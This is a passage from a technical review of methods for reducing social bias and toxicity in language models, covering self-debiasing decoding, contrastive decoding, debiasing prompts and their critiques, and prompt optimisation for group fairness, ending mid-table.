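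The test texts were sentences that GPT-2 had generated for RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for studying toxic output. The labels came from Perspective API, an automatic classifier of online comments. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, severely toxic, sexually explicit, threatening or profane, or that it attacks someone's identity. For each of these six attributes, Schick and colleagues took the 10,000 sentences with the highest estimates and the 10,000 with the lowest.

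The largest GPT-2 model, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion weights and classified 72.7% of the sentences correctly on average. The largest T5, with 11 billion, reached 87.3%, while the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, since the selection leaves out borderline sentences. The labels are also imperfect. On a small sample, human toxicity ratings correlated with Perspective's at only 0.65, about the same as GPT2-XL's scores did (0.64). None of the six attributes covers a politely worded stereotype, such as a model's preference for "manager" after "he".

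A developer could use self-diagnosis to discard bad text or have the model revise it, but only after the model has written it. Self-debiasing intervenes earlier, as the model chooses each word.

### How the penalty works

Let x be the input so far, and let b(x) be the same input with a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front. For each new word, the method has four steps:

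1. Run the model on x and on b(x), which gives two probabilities for every word w in the vocabulary.
2. Compute the difference, Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | b(x)). It is negative for words that the biased prompt favours.
3. Multiply p(w | x) by a scaling factor α, which is 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0 and exp(λΔ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0. The decay constant λ controls the strength of the penalty.
4. Rescale the results to sum to one, choose a word and add it to both inputs.

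Suppose a word has a probability of 0.10 after the plain input and 0.16 after the biased one, so that Δ is −0.06. With λ = 10, its weight falls to 0.10 × exp(−0.6), or about 0.055. With λ = 50, it falls to 0.10 × exp(−3), or about 0.005. If no other word is penalised, rescaling raises these weights to 0.057 and 0.0055.

To suppress several kinds of text at once, the method computes a difference for each description y and uses the lowest:

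Δ(w) = min over y of [p(w | x) − p(w | b(x, y))].

A word therefore loses weight if any one description makes it more likely. Each description requires its own run of the model, in addition to the run without a description, so six descriptions require seven runs for every word.

Because Δ is a difference, not a ratio, the method barely affects rare words. A word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.006 has become six times as likely, but with λ = 10 it keeps 95% of its weight. The penalty is also weak when the model is almost certain. A word with probability 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, so with λ = 10 it keeps at least 61% of its weight and remains by far the most likely. That may be why, in one published example, GPT2-XL continued a police report with the same repeated death threat whether or not self-debiasing was on.

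### Results on toxic text

Schick and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on 1,225 prompts that lead many models to write toxic text, using descriptions of all six attributes at once. They counted a continuation as having an attribute if Perspective's estimated probability was 50% or more. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text (here, Wikipedia articles), so lower is better.

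| Version of GPT2-XL | Average rate of flagged text (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4 | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6 | 21.4 |
| Ban on 403 words | 27.2 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 32.8 | 18.8 |

At its weakest setting, self-debiasing did about as well as the list of banned words, and combining the two lowered the rate to 22.2%.

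Perspective supplied both the labels and the definitions on which the descriptions were based, so the results needed an independent check. Three crowdworkers rated each continuation for 100 of the prompts. They found the attributes in 25.2% of the original continuations on average and in 12.7% with λ = 100. Perspective's rates on this sample were higher but fell by a similar proportion, from 43.8% to 19.7%. The crowdworkers also judged the debiased text slightly more fluent, despite its worse perplexity.

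It is less clear that the descriptions are responsible. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Large with λ = 100 and changed only the wording of the descriptions. The original wording lowered the average rate of flagged text from 22.2% to 9.7%. Opposite descriptions, such as "polite, respectful, or reasonable language", lowered it to 13.0%, although penalising polite words should have raised it. Strings of random letters lowered it to 15.8%, about half the reduction from the original wording.

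The penalty's form may explain this. Any sentence placed in front of the input shifts the probabilities somewhat, and the largest absolute shifts tend to affect the likeliest words. On prompts chosen because they lead to toxic text, the likeliest words are often toxic, so penalising them almost at random would help. The original descriptions did work best, which means that their content contributes something. (The rates in the two papers are not comparable, partly because updates to Perspective change its scores for the same text.)

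### Suppressing a description is not equalising groups

Self-debiasing does not compare groups, so it does not impose the sameness constraint. Suppose a model gives "manager" a probability of 0.8 after "he" and 0.3 after "she". If a description of gender discrimination doesn't make "manager" more likely in either sentence, the method leaves the gap unchanged. If it makes the word more likely only after "she", the gap widens. A model that insulted men and women equally would satisfy the constraint, but self-debiasing would still lower the probability of the insults.

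CrowS-Pairs compares groups, and results on it show how much suppression can still help. Schick and colleagues put "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:" before the sentences about gender, did the same for the other eight categories, and set λ to 50. The ideal score on CrowS-Pairs is 50%.

| Category | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 60.5 → 56.8 | 59.7 → 56.4 | 65.5 → 58.8 |
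| Gender | 58.0 → 51.9 | 55.3 → 54.2 | 58.4 → 54.2 |
| Race or colour | 58.1 → 54.5 | 60.1 → 54.1 | 64.2 → 52.3 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 77.4 | 65.5 → 69.1 | 64.3 → 67.9 |

The overall score improved for every model, but bias about sexual orientation got worse in all three. Schick and colleagues point to a pair of sentences, one about not trusting gay men and the other about not trusting straight men. Both discriminate because of sexual orientation, so the description fits both, and penalising the words it favours doesn't necessarily bring their scores closer. Some categories contain only a few dozen pairs, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

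### Why not ask for unbiased text?

It would be simpler to tell the model what to avoid. Schick and colleagues give three reasons for their indirect approach:

- A direct request usually contains a negation ("does not contain a threat"), which the language models of the time often handled badly.
- Separate runs make it easy to suppress several attributes at once.
- A direct request affects every word. People rarely announce that a text is not racist unless it has something to do with racism, so a model that has learned from their writing will move towards that topic. Self-debiasing leaves the relative probabilities of all unpenalised words exactly as they were.

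Experiments on OPT-6.7B, a model without instruction training, support their concern. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) measured how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 0.5 for each of 40 occupations. Adding a prefix stating that the text does not exhibit gender stereotypes increased the average distance from 0.201 to 0.254. A similar prefix against toxic language made the model's output more toxic.

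Models trained to follow instructions respond differently. Morabito and colleagues told a version of GPT-3 to be "positive, polite, respectful" and so on, and the average rate of flagged text fell from 11.9% to 7.2%. The opposite instruction raised it to 32.6%, so the model was responding to the meaning of the instruction. The positive instruction contains no negation and covers several attributes in one sentence, so the first two reasons are much weaker here.

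Language models still make errors when a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) put questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" to eight models that had answered the original question correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models repeated it more often when they had been more confident.

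Explicitly banning a word fails in a similar pattern. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a given word. The model still used it in 5% of samples when the word's original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that such instructions make the forbidden word more likely. In Rana's experiment, this happened in only 27% of the failures. Most failures occurred because the instruction didn't lower the word's probability enough.

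In these experiments, the model is told to avoid one specific answer that is often nearly certain. An instruction to avoid stereotypes doesn't name a word to avoid, and a sentence about someone's job usually has many reasonable completions. The original objection is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out direct instructions, though they may be least reliable where a model's association is strongest. Self-debiasing has the same weakness, since its penalty shrinks as a word's probability approaches 1.

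### Later methods that compare two runs

Pei and colleagues keep the biased prefix but replace the difference in probabilities with a ratio. At the strength they use against bias, the new weight of a word is

p(w | x)² / p(w | b(x)).

If the biased prompt raises a word's probability from 0.10 to 0.16, the method reduces the word's weight to 0.0625. The method also affects rare words, since a word that rises from 0.001 to 0.006 loses five sixths of its weight. With the prefix "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes", the average distance of the pronoun probability from 0.5 fell from 0.201 to 0.157. The drawback is that words the prefix makes less likely gain weight, even if they have nothing to do with gender.

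Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, also compare ratios but restrict the penalty to words that the unwanted prompt favours, as in self-debiasing. They had Llama-2-13b reply to 2,000 toxic messages from the forum 4chan. The average toxicity score was 0.288 without control, 0.251 with self-debiasing, 0.208 with PREADD and 0.201 with the restricted penalty, which also had the lowest perplexity. They ran self-debiasing only with λ = 10, the weakest setting in its original experiments. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) applies the same idea to the safety of chat models by penalising what the model would write under a harmful system prompt.

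Bias can also come from the input itself. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, runs a model with and without a context that encourages a stereotype, then subtracts some of the context's effect from the scores of the possible answers. A refined version concentrates the penalty on words related to the context. On a multiple-choice form of StereoSet, this version lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of stereotyped answers from 61.5% to 23.4%. Xia treats this as a 62% reduction in bias, but the share of anti-stereotyped answers rose from 36.5% to 68.4%. StereoSet's standard is a balance between the two, so the method overcorrected and left the model farther from neutral than it began.

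None of these methods compares one group with another. *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2023) does so to expose bias. It adapts the scaling function of self-debiasing to exaggerate the difference between two versions of an input. When asked why a doctor failed "her" or "his" interview, a T5 model ordinarily explains that the doctor was too nervous. With strong contrast, it says that the doctor wore the wrong outfit when the pronoun is "her", and that the doctor lacked the required skills and experience when it is "his".

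COFT, by Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), comes closest to enforcing the sameness constraint during decoding. It runs the model on the prompt and on a copy in which neutral markers replace the words that identify a group. It then mixes the two sets of scores:

mixed score = (1 − λ) × score with the group words + λ × score with the markers.

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the odds of "manager" against "receptionist" are 4 to 1 after "he", 1 to 4 after "she" and even after the marker. With λ = 0.6, a value that Fayyazi and colleagues chose in tuning, the odds become about 1.7 to 1 after "he" and 1 to 1.7 after "she". If the two prompts differ only in the masked words, λ = 1 would give them identical probabilities for the next word.

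COFT also discards words that are too unlikely in either the mixed or the masked distribution. It uses other text to set the threshold so that the correct next word is kept at least 90% of the time. This statistical guarantee does not limit the remaining difference between groups.

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-13B. The version of self-debiasing in it subtracts scores instead of using the original scaling function.

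| Measure | Original | Self-debiasing | COFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of biased answers on BBQ | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Gap in selection rates on hiring data | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (%) | 47.9 | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| Tokens per second | 120.4 | 112.1 | 108.2 |

The CrowS-Pairs results are harder to interpret. Fayyazi and colleagues subtract the usual score from 100 and treat higher as better, reporting a rise from 58.7 to 63.5. On the usual scale, the score fell from 41.3 to 36.5, further from the ideal of 50.

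COFT can only mask words that a person or program has identified as revealing the group. If COFT masks "female" but not "wife", the masked copy still reveals the group. The same happens if the model writes "she", because COFT adds each new word to both copies.

Methods that adjust scores in this way need the model's probabilities for many possible words, which some commercial services do not provide. Morabito and colleagues could not test self-debiasing on GPT-3 for this reason. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this requirement by using a separate model to score each candidate word for bias and fluency. The result therefore depends on which words that model scores as biased.

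## Written instructions and multi-step prompts

Debiasing with written instructions doesn't require access to the model's weights or word probabilities. Any user of a chat model can add "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" to a prompt. Unlike training with a fairness loss, this method involves no check that the answers for men and women match.

A model may meet a written fairness requirement only roughly. It has to be good at following instructions and to have learned from its training text what people mean by "unbiased". The word covers several incompatible requirements. In a sentence about a nurse, an unbiased pronoun could be "she" half the time, "she" as often as women hold the job, or always "they".

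### Fairness instructions to GPT-3

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, tested an instruction on BBQ, where the right answer is "unknown" for ambiguous questions and a named person for disambiguated ones. They first deliberately biased GPT-3 with a prompt containing eight ambiguous questions, all given the stereotyped answer. They then put the two-sentence instruction before every test question. The first sentence is a request to treat people of different religions, races, ages and so on equally. The second begins "When we do not have sufficient information, we should choose the unknown option".

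| Prompt | Accuracy, ambiguous (%) | Accuracy, disambiguated (%) | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| Eight stereotyped examples | 2.6 | 97.3 | 24.7 |
| The same examples and the instruction | 96.6 | 51.5 | 1.9 |
| Eight balanced examples | 96.8 | 76.0 | 2.4 |

The instruction clearly overrode the examples. Earlier researchers had found that RoBERTa, a much smaller model, did not respond to ethical advice in this way. But GPT-3 now got almost half of the disambiguated questions wrong. The instruction's second sentence also gives away the right answer to every ambiguous question, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 understood the request for equal treatment.

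Balanced examples worked as well on ambiguous questions and did less damage on unambiguous ones. Examples that all contradicted the stereotype produced a bias score of 23.6, almost as high as the score with stereotyped examples. The contradicting examples seem mainly to have taught the model never to answer "unknown", so it relied on its own associations instead.

The order of the examples matters too. On WinoBias, the pronoun test, 16 balanced examples in random order left a gap of 8.1 points between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences of the harder type. When the anti-stereotypical examples came last, the gap was 21.0 points.

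### Larger models and a reasoning step

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, studied how the effect of an instruction depends on the model. The team, from Anthropic, used eight sizes of chat model, from 810 million to 175 billion weights, and saved versions from different stages of reinforcement learning on human feedback. They posed each problem in three ways:

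- the question alone;
- the question followed by an instruction to be unbiased;
- the question, the instruction and a reasoning step. The model's reply starts with "Let's think about how to answer the question in a way that avoids bias", the model continues the thought, and a second message asks for its final choice.

On ambiguous BBQ questions without an instruction, the bias score stayed near zero in the smaller models and rose to about 0.20 in the larger ones. In the largest model, the instruction alone reduced the score by about 43%, and the instruction with reasoning reduced it by about 84%.

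Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the ability to correct bias on request appears at 22 billion weights. The BBQ results are weak evidence for a threshold, because the smaller models had almost no measured bias to correct (a model that guesses also scores zero). In their second test, which is better evidence, the models filled in the pronoun in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour." The researchers correlated the probability of a female pronoun with the real share of women in each occupation. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, and the instruction lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion weights. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold, and later researchers have used similar prompts to change the answers of models with seven or eight billion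 weights.

The pronoun test also shows that different instructions can impose different constraints. With the reasoning step, the largest model mostly wrote "their", and the correlation fell to about zero. When another prompt included the real figures, such as "a 90% chance that you use female pronouns", the correlation rose to nearly 1. A developer could therefore ask for either independence from gender or agreement with employment data, but the second requires someone to supply the figures.

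In the third test, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. Without an instruction, the largest model favoured white students by 3 percentage points. With a reasoning step and an instruction to disregard race, it overcorrected and favoured Black students by 7 points.

The direction of the bias depended on how much reinforcement learning the model had received. With the instruction alone, the largest model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 training steps, neither group at around 600, and Black students by 10 points after 1,000.

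Reasoning does not reduce bias by itself. Ganguli and colleagues cite earlier work in which the generic prompt "Let's think step by step" made GPT-3 models more stereotyped. Their own prompt instructs the model to reason about avoiding bias. *Self-correcting for Debiasing Large Language Models* describes how bias can spread through a chain of reasoning and proposes training models to interrupt this spread.

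### Having the model revise its own text

Furniturewala and colleagues compared three procedures that differ in how much feedback the model gets before its final answer:

- **Prefix prompting** takes one call to the model. It puts a sentence such as "The following text is unbiased and does not discriminate against people" in front of the user's request. A role version begins "You are an unbiased person".
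- **Self-refinement** takes two calls. The model answers with the prefix in place, and then receives its own answer ("Here is a text you generated") with a request to refer to it and write something unbiased.
- **Implication prompting** takes three calls. The model answers normally, writes out what its answer implies, and then produces a new version with both texts in view. One of the worked examples for the second call is "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women", with the implication that women are less qualified.

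The table shows stereotype scores on StereoSet, where 50 is ideal. The scores are for the versions of each procedure that give an instruction rather than a role.

| Model | No debiasing | Prefix | Self-refinement | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 66.07 | 66.60 | 61.69 | 61.93 |
| Mistral | 63.69 | 65.40 | 59.34 | 58.58 |
| MPT-Instruct | 65.38 | 67.44 | 60.42 | 59.33 |
| Llama-2 | 64.78 | 66.85 | 61.11 | 60.35 |

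The prefix made every model slightly more stereotyped. It describes the text that follows but doesn't ask for anything, which may be a poor way to prompt a model. Schick and colleagues had warned that such statements could draw a model towards the topic they mention.

The two longer procedures removed between a quarter and two fifths of the excess over 50, and language modelling scores stayed within about 2.5 points of the original. The third call added little, since implication prompting beat self-refinement by only about one point on three models and did slightly worse on the fourth. A second round of refinement also made little difference.

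Furniturewala and colleagues conclude that explaining why a text is biased helps the model write a fair one. But explanations written by TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, worked about as well as those from models several times larger. The quality of the explanation may therefore matter less than the request to try again. A control that asked for a second attempt without mentioning bias would help separate the two effects.

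Results on free text were less consistent. Regard measures how favourably a text presents a group, and the aim is for two groups to receive equal regard. With implication prompting based on worked examples, the average gap in regard across gender, race and sexual orientation fell from 0.13 to 0.04 for GPT-J and from 0.16 to 0.06 for Mistral. For Llama-2 it rose from 0.08 to 0.14, and none of the nine prompts tested brought it below 0.08. Each group's score comes from only about 100 sentences, so gaps of this size are uncertain.

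Debiasing can change a model's output only modestly. In one published example, a model asked to continue "The woman worked as" wrote "a nurse" both without debiasing and with the prefix. The other procedures produced a receptionist, a teacher and a social worker, all jobs held by more women than men in the United States.

### Explaining first or answering twice

Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, wanted short prompts that would work for any social group. Their method shares a name with the self-debiasing of Schick and colleagues but doesn't alter any word probabilities. Both procedures call the model twice. The first procedure gives the model the question and the options with the request "Explain which answers rely on invalid assumptions", then asks it to answer. The second, called reprompting, has the model answer first and then sends it the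 message "Remove bias from your answer by answering the question again with a single letter."

On 15,556 ambiguous BBQ questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 with explanation and 0.023 with reprompting. Its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 83.8% and 82.1%, respectively. Reprompting had the lower bias score despite producing more errors because its errors were more evenly divided between stereotyped answers and their opposites.

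Reprompting turned 19.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 3.9% from right to wrong. Both procedures also lowered bias in most categories for GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On questions about age, GPT-4o mini's bias score fell from 0.400 to 0.052 with explanation and to 0.005 with reprompting.

The explanations were often sensible. For example, when asked whether a grandfather or a daughter forgets things, GPT-3.5 first chose the grandfather. It then explained that people of any age can be forgetful and changed its answer to "unknown".

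### Several personas in one model

Telling a model to answer as a member of one social group can introduce that group's stereotypes or prejudices. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, try to make use of this by having the model take opposing identities and reconcile them. For a question about whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, the procedure is:

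1. Prompt the model separately as the grandfather, as the grandson and as a neutral member of the public. An example prompt is "Adopt the identity of a grandfather". Each persona gives an answer with reasons.
2. Show each persona all three responses and ask for "an updated response without any social bias". Do this three times.
3. Remove the personas, show the model the latest responses and ask for a final answer.

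This takes 3 + 3 × 3 + 1 = 13 calls per question. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 60% to 91%, while accuracy on disambiguated questions fell from 90% to 88%. Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions outnumbered opposite answers by 2.8 percentage points, down from 7.8. But on disambiguated questions, the model was more accurate when the facts fitted the stereotype, and this gap grew from 7.1 to 8.8 points.

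More computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Running an ordinary prompt 15 times and taking the most common answer gave an average accuracy of 79% across both kinds of question, compared with 89% for the personas. Without the neutral persona, average accuracy fell to 78%. On a sample of 880 questions, GPT-3.5 became less biased with the personas but no more accurate.

On StereoSet, Chen and colleagues replaced the unrelated option with "unknown" and counted it as the only correct answer, so a model scored by declining to choose. Accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 24% to 61%.

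The personas also come from BBQ's own labels, which give the model the two groups that matter in each question. Users' questions have no such labels, so Chen and colleagues suggest broader personas for them, such as an observer alert to gender bias, but their experiments used the labels.

### The routes from a group to an answer

Li, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Fairness: Integrating Causality to Debias Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why different instructions might work. (The paper shares only its main title with the soft-prompt method of Chisca and colleagues.) They call a decision unbiased if it is statistically independent of a social category such as gender. They accept that some decisions, such as those about medical treatment, should depend on the category.

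In their account, a model links gender with occupation because its training text is a selective sample. A complete collection of possible stories might include 100 about each combination of man or woman and chief executive or secretary, so that gender and job are unrelated. If the training text includes 80 of the stories about male executives, 80 about female secretaries and 20 about each of the other two combinations, then 80% of the men in it are executives. A model trained on this text learns an association that is absent from the full collection.

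A prompt cannot undo that selection, but it can act as a second one by changing which of the model's learned associations shape the answer. Li, Tang and colleagues identify two routes by which group information can reach a decision. Take a sentence in which "she" could refer to a teacher or a driver:

- **Through text that mentions the group.** The model connects "she" with "teacher" and answers accordingly. Instructions that discourage biased reasoning, such as a request not to rely on gender stereotypes, are meant to block this route.
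- **Through the model's representation of facts that don't mention the group.** Training may have tied particular people and situations to a gender even when the wording is neutral. Instructions that encourage reasoning from facts are meant to control this route. One approach removes gender from the question, asks which of the two situations is more likely in real life, and has the model apply that answer to the original sentence.

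They argue that most earlier prompts address only the first route. They prove that a decision becomes independent of the social category if prompts meet all the framework's objectives. The proof assumes that the model takes the prompt properly into account, which they expect of a well-trained and well-aligned model. Whether real models do so is the main uncertainty about every method in this section. Users cannot check this directly, because the framework's routes run through internal representations that nobody observes.

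Li, Tang and colleagues report that their prompts reduced bias more than earlier ones did. But a later paper, *Bias after Prompting* (2025), tested these prompts, the explanation method of Gallegos and colleagues, and other methods, and found that none consistently stopped bias from transferring from the original model to the prompted one.

### Recognising bias or avoiding the question

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* that much of the method's apparent success is superficial. They first tested whether Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo can recognise bias. They showed each model a BBQ passage with a question and an answer, then asked "Does the above context and response contain bias" about the relevant category. The right reply is "yes" for a stereotyped answer to an ambiguous question and "no" for a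 correct answer to a disambiguated one.

On questions about physical appearance, Llama-2 gave "yes" a probability of 99% for biased answers and 97% for unbiased ones. The figures were 90% and 86% for Mistral, and 89% and 79% for GPT-3.5. These models hardly distinguished a stereotype from a justified conclusion about a member of a stereotyped group.

The question's wording may exaggerate the failure because it covers the context as well as the response, and a reader could reasonably call some BBQ passages biased whatever the answer. When the researchers asked instead about discriminatory language or assumptions, GPT-3.5's figures were 89% and 60%, a much clearer distinction. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reaches a similarly negative conclusion from a different task, finding that models are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback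 effectively.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues then applied three debiasing prompts to BBQ. They took reprompting from Gallegos and colleagues and the reasoning prompt from Ganguli and colleagues. The third was their own suffix, such as "The answer that does not contain bias about gender is". The table lists some of their results alongside those from other studies. The disambiguated figures for Gallegos and colleagues are totals of their published counts for nine social groups.

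| Prompt and model | Study | Ambiguous accuracy (%) | Disambiguated accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, Mistral-7B | Yang, Zhan and colleagues | 35.9 → 90.0 | 77.3 → 17.1 |
| Reasoning, Mistral-7B | Yang, Zhan and colleagues | 35.9 → 85.3 | 77.3 → 37.1 |
| Reasoning, GPT-3.5 | Yang, Zhan and colleagues | 78.6 → 98.0 | 89.1 → 71.5 |
| Explanation, GPT-3.5 | Gallegos and colleagues | 69.8 → 83.8 | 88.9 → 43.6 |
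| Reprompting, GPT-3.5 | Gallegos and colleagues | 69.8 → 82.1 | 88.9 → 50.3 |
| Reprompting, Llama-3.1-70B | Chen and colleagues | 91.9 → 98.5 | 86.8 → 79.3 |
| Personas, Llama-3.1-8B | Chen and colleagues | 60.1 → 90.5 | 90.0 → 87.6 |
| Personas, Llama-3.1-70B | Chen and colleagues | 91.9 → 98.6 | 86.8 → 87.1 |

With the suffix, Mistral answered "unknown" to 77% of the disambiguated questions, up from 13%, even though the text contained the answers. Its bias score on those questions improved from 4.69 to 3.10 on a scale from −100 to 100, because the score ignores "unknown" answers. Judged by the bias score alone, this model would therefore look like a success.

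The researchers also tested the models without the "unknown" option. They read the results as further evidence of evasion, but the figures for Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show a real shift away from stereotyped answers. On ambiguous questions, Mistral chose the stereotyped person 57% of the time and the other person 42% without the suffix, compared with 47% and 46% with it. On CrowS-Pairs items turned into questions, Llama went from 56% stereotyped and 29% less stereotyped answers to 43% and 44% when the suffix was added. The remaining answers were refusals.

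The results on disambiguated questions are more damaging. Without the "unknown" option, Mistral gave wrong answers, contradicting the text, 12% of the time normally and 30% with the suffix. The suffix may make Mistral rely less on everything in the question, evidence as well as stereotypes, which would explain both results.

Similarly, on StereoSet items that offer a choice of follow-up sentences, the suffix overcorrected Mistral's stereotype score from a nearly perfect 50.2 to 34.0. The language modelling score fell from 73.3 to 46.8.

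### How well the methods withstand the criticism

Gallegos and colleagues also found this shift towards "unknown", but respond that a model unsure of its answer should perhaps be cautious instead of biased. That is a good defence where the text leaves the answer open, but GPT-3.5 had answered 89% of the disambiguated questions correctly before the prompt made it cautious. A user who gives the model payment records and asks which of two people missed a payment gains nothing from the answer "cannot be determined".

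The "unknown" answers account for only part of the loss. With the explanation prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 44% of the disambiguated questions correctly and chose "unknown" for 13%. The published counts do not show how many of the remaining answers named the wrong person and how many were unusable.

GPT-4o mini did better, though its accuracy on disambiguated questions still fell from 94% to 82% with explanation and to 61% with reprompting. Nearly all the correct answers it lost changed to "unknown". Asking the model to examine the assumptions behind each option lowered accuracy much less than telling it to remove bias from an answer it had already given. The reprompting message implies that the first answer was biased, which may be why the model changed so many correct answers.

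Ganguli and colleagues checked for this problem in 2023. They report high accuracy on disambiguated questions in all three conditions, so an instruction to be unbiased does not always make a model evasive. However, Yang, Zhan and colleagues found that the same reasoning prompt lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 18 points. The difference could come from the models' training or from details of the set-up. A developer cannot assume that a prompt tested on one model is safe on another.

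Chen and colleagues cite the critique and come closest to answering it with data. Their personas reduced bias on ambiguous questions with little or no loss on disambiguated ones in both Llama models. But for the 70-billion-parameter model, taking the most common of several answers to an ordinary prompt gave 91.4% accuracy on disambiguated questions, compared with 87.1% for the personas. Average accuracy over both kinds of question differed by at most 0.2 points between the two methods, so the personas lowered the bias score without measurably improving accuracy.

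The BBQ results above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may respond differently to the same prompts. Tests of newer models should include cases where the correct answer, given the evidence, matches a stereotype.

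## Fairness between groups in prompted decisions

An instruction in the prompt can change a model's answer to a single question, but demographic parity and equal opportunity compare rates across many decisions. A model that handles loan applications one at a time has no information about those rates, so a developer who wants to meet either constraint has to measure the rates separately and then adjust the prompt or correct the model's decisions afterwards.

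### Why a prompt about one case is not enough

Suppose a prompted model approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. To reach demographic parity at an approval rate of 40%, it would have to reject ten of the men it now approves and accept ten more women. The developer can add "approve men and women at the same rate" to every prompt, but a single application doesn't show the current approval rates or whether the decision on that applicant should change.

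Wording is also hard to adjust by degrees. In conventional machine learning, a developer raises the weight on a fairness penalty until the gap between groups is small enough. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* points out that a fairness instruction has no such weight.

An outer loop around the model can supply the missing information:

1. Run the model with a candidate prompt on a large set of cases for which the developer knows each person's group.
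2. Compute the rate for each group.
3. Change the instruction, the worked examples or the trained prompt vectors to narrow the gap.
4. Repeat, and keep the prompt with the best combination of fairness and accuracy.

### Four ways to narrow the gap on tabular data

Cherepanova and colleagues tested this approach on four datasets of personal records, aiming for equal selection rates for men and women. The task in Adult (1994 US census data) and ACS Income (2018 survey data from New York State) is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task in ACS Coverage is to predict whether a person has public health insurance, and in German Credit, whether a bank customer is a good risk. A program turned each record into a line of text, and the prompt also included a short summary of what tends to predict the outcome.

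The researchers first wrote fairness instructions by hand, such as "Ignore sex completely when making predictions". Some of these helped some models, but none worked for all of them. Fair prompt optimisation automates the search. In each of 100 rounds, the model receives the fairest instruction found so far, two random earlier ones, and the selection rates each produced. It then writes a new one-sentence instruction and makes predictions with it.

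Small differences in the resulting instructions had large effects. For Mistral 7B on ACS Income, an instruction to favour women by 3% gave a parity ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher) of 0.98, while one to favour them by 1% gave 0.86. For Llama 3 8B on Adult, an instruction to balance selection rates across marital statuses gave a ratio of 0.999, while a similar one for education levels gave 0.673.

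The loop rewards any instruction that brings the rates together, even a strange one. The fairest instruction for Llama 3 8B on ACS Coverage was to predict insurance for men who are unemployed or have a lower income, and for women who are employed or have a higher income. These opposite rules for the two sexes produced a ratio of 0.998. Hardt and colleagues had warned that a decision-maker could satisfy demographic parity in ways like this.

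Soft prompt tuning builds the constraint into a loss function. The researchers trained 50 prompt vectors, starting from the embeddings of the task instructions, on 1,000 records. They assumed that no true labels were available, so the training labels were the model's own earlier predictions. The loss is

L = cross-entropy with the earlier predictions + 0.5 × |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)|.

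The cross-entropy term keeps the predictions close to the original ones, and the penalty narrows the gap between the two groups' predictions within each batch of 50 or 60 records. Because the penalty uses the model's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no decisions, it changes smoothly as the vectors change, which gradient training requires.

With few-shot prompting, the developer puts solved examples before the case to be decided. Cherepanova and colleagues chose examples that resembled the person in question and had the same sex, again labelled with the model's own predictions. They tried six shares of positive examples for women and six for men, for a total of 36 combinations. Raising the share in women's prompts raised the women's selection rate, eventually above the men's. The share made little difference when the examples were random instead of similar. The developer can use the share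 almost like an adjustable setting, but a man and a woman with otherwise identical records get different prompts by design.

In self-refinement, the model makes predictions for 40 people together and compares the groups' selection rates. If the rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, it flips the decisions it considers closest to the borderline. This puts the group rates into the prompt. However, a person's result can depend on who else is in the batch, and the researchers warn that similar people may receive different decisions.

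The first number in each cell below is accuracy in percent, and the second is the parity ratio, for which the ideal is 1.

| Model and method | Adult | German Credit | ACS Coverage | ACS Income |
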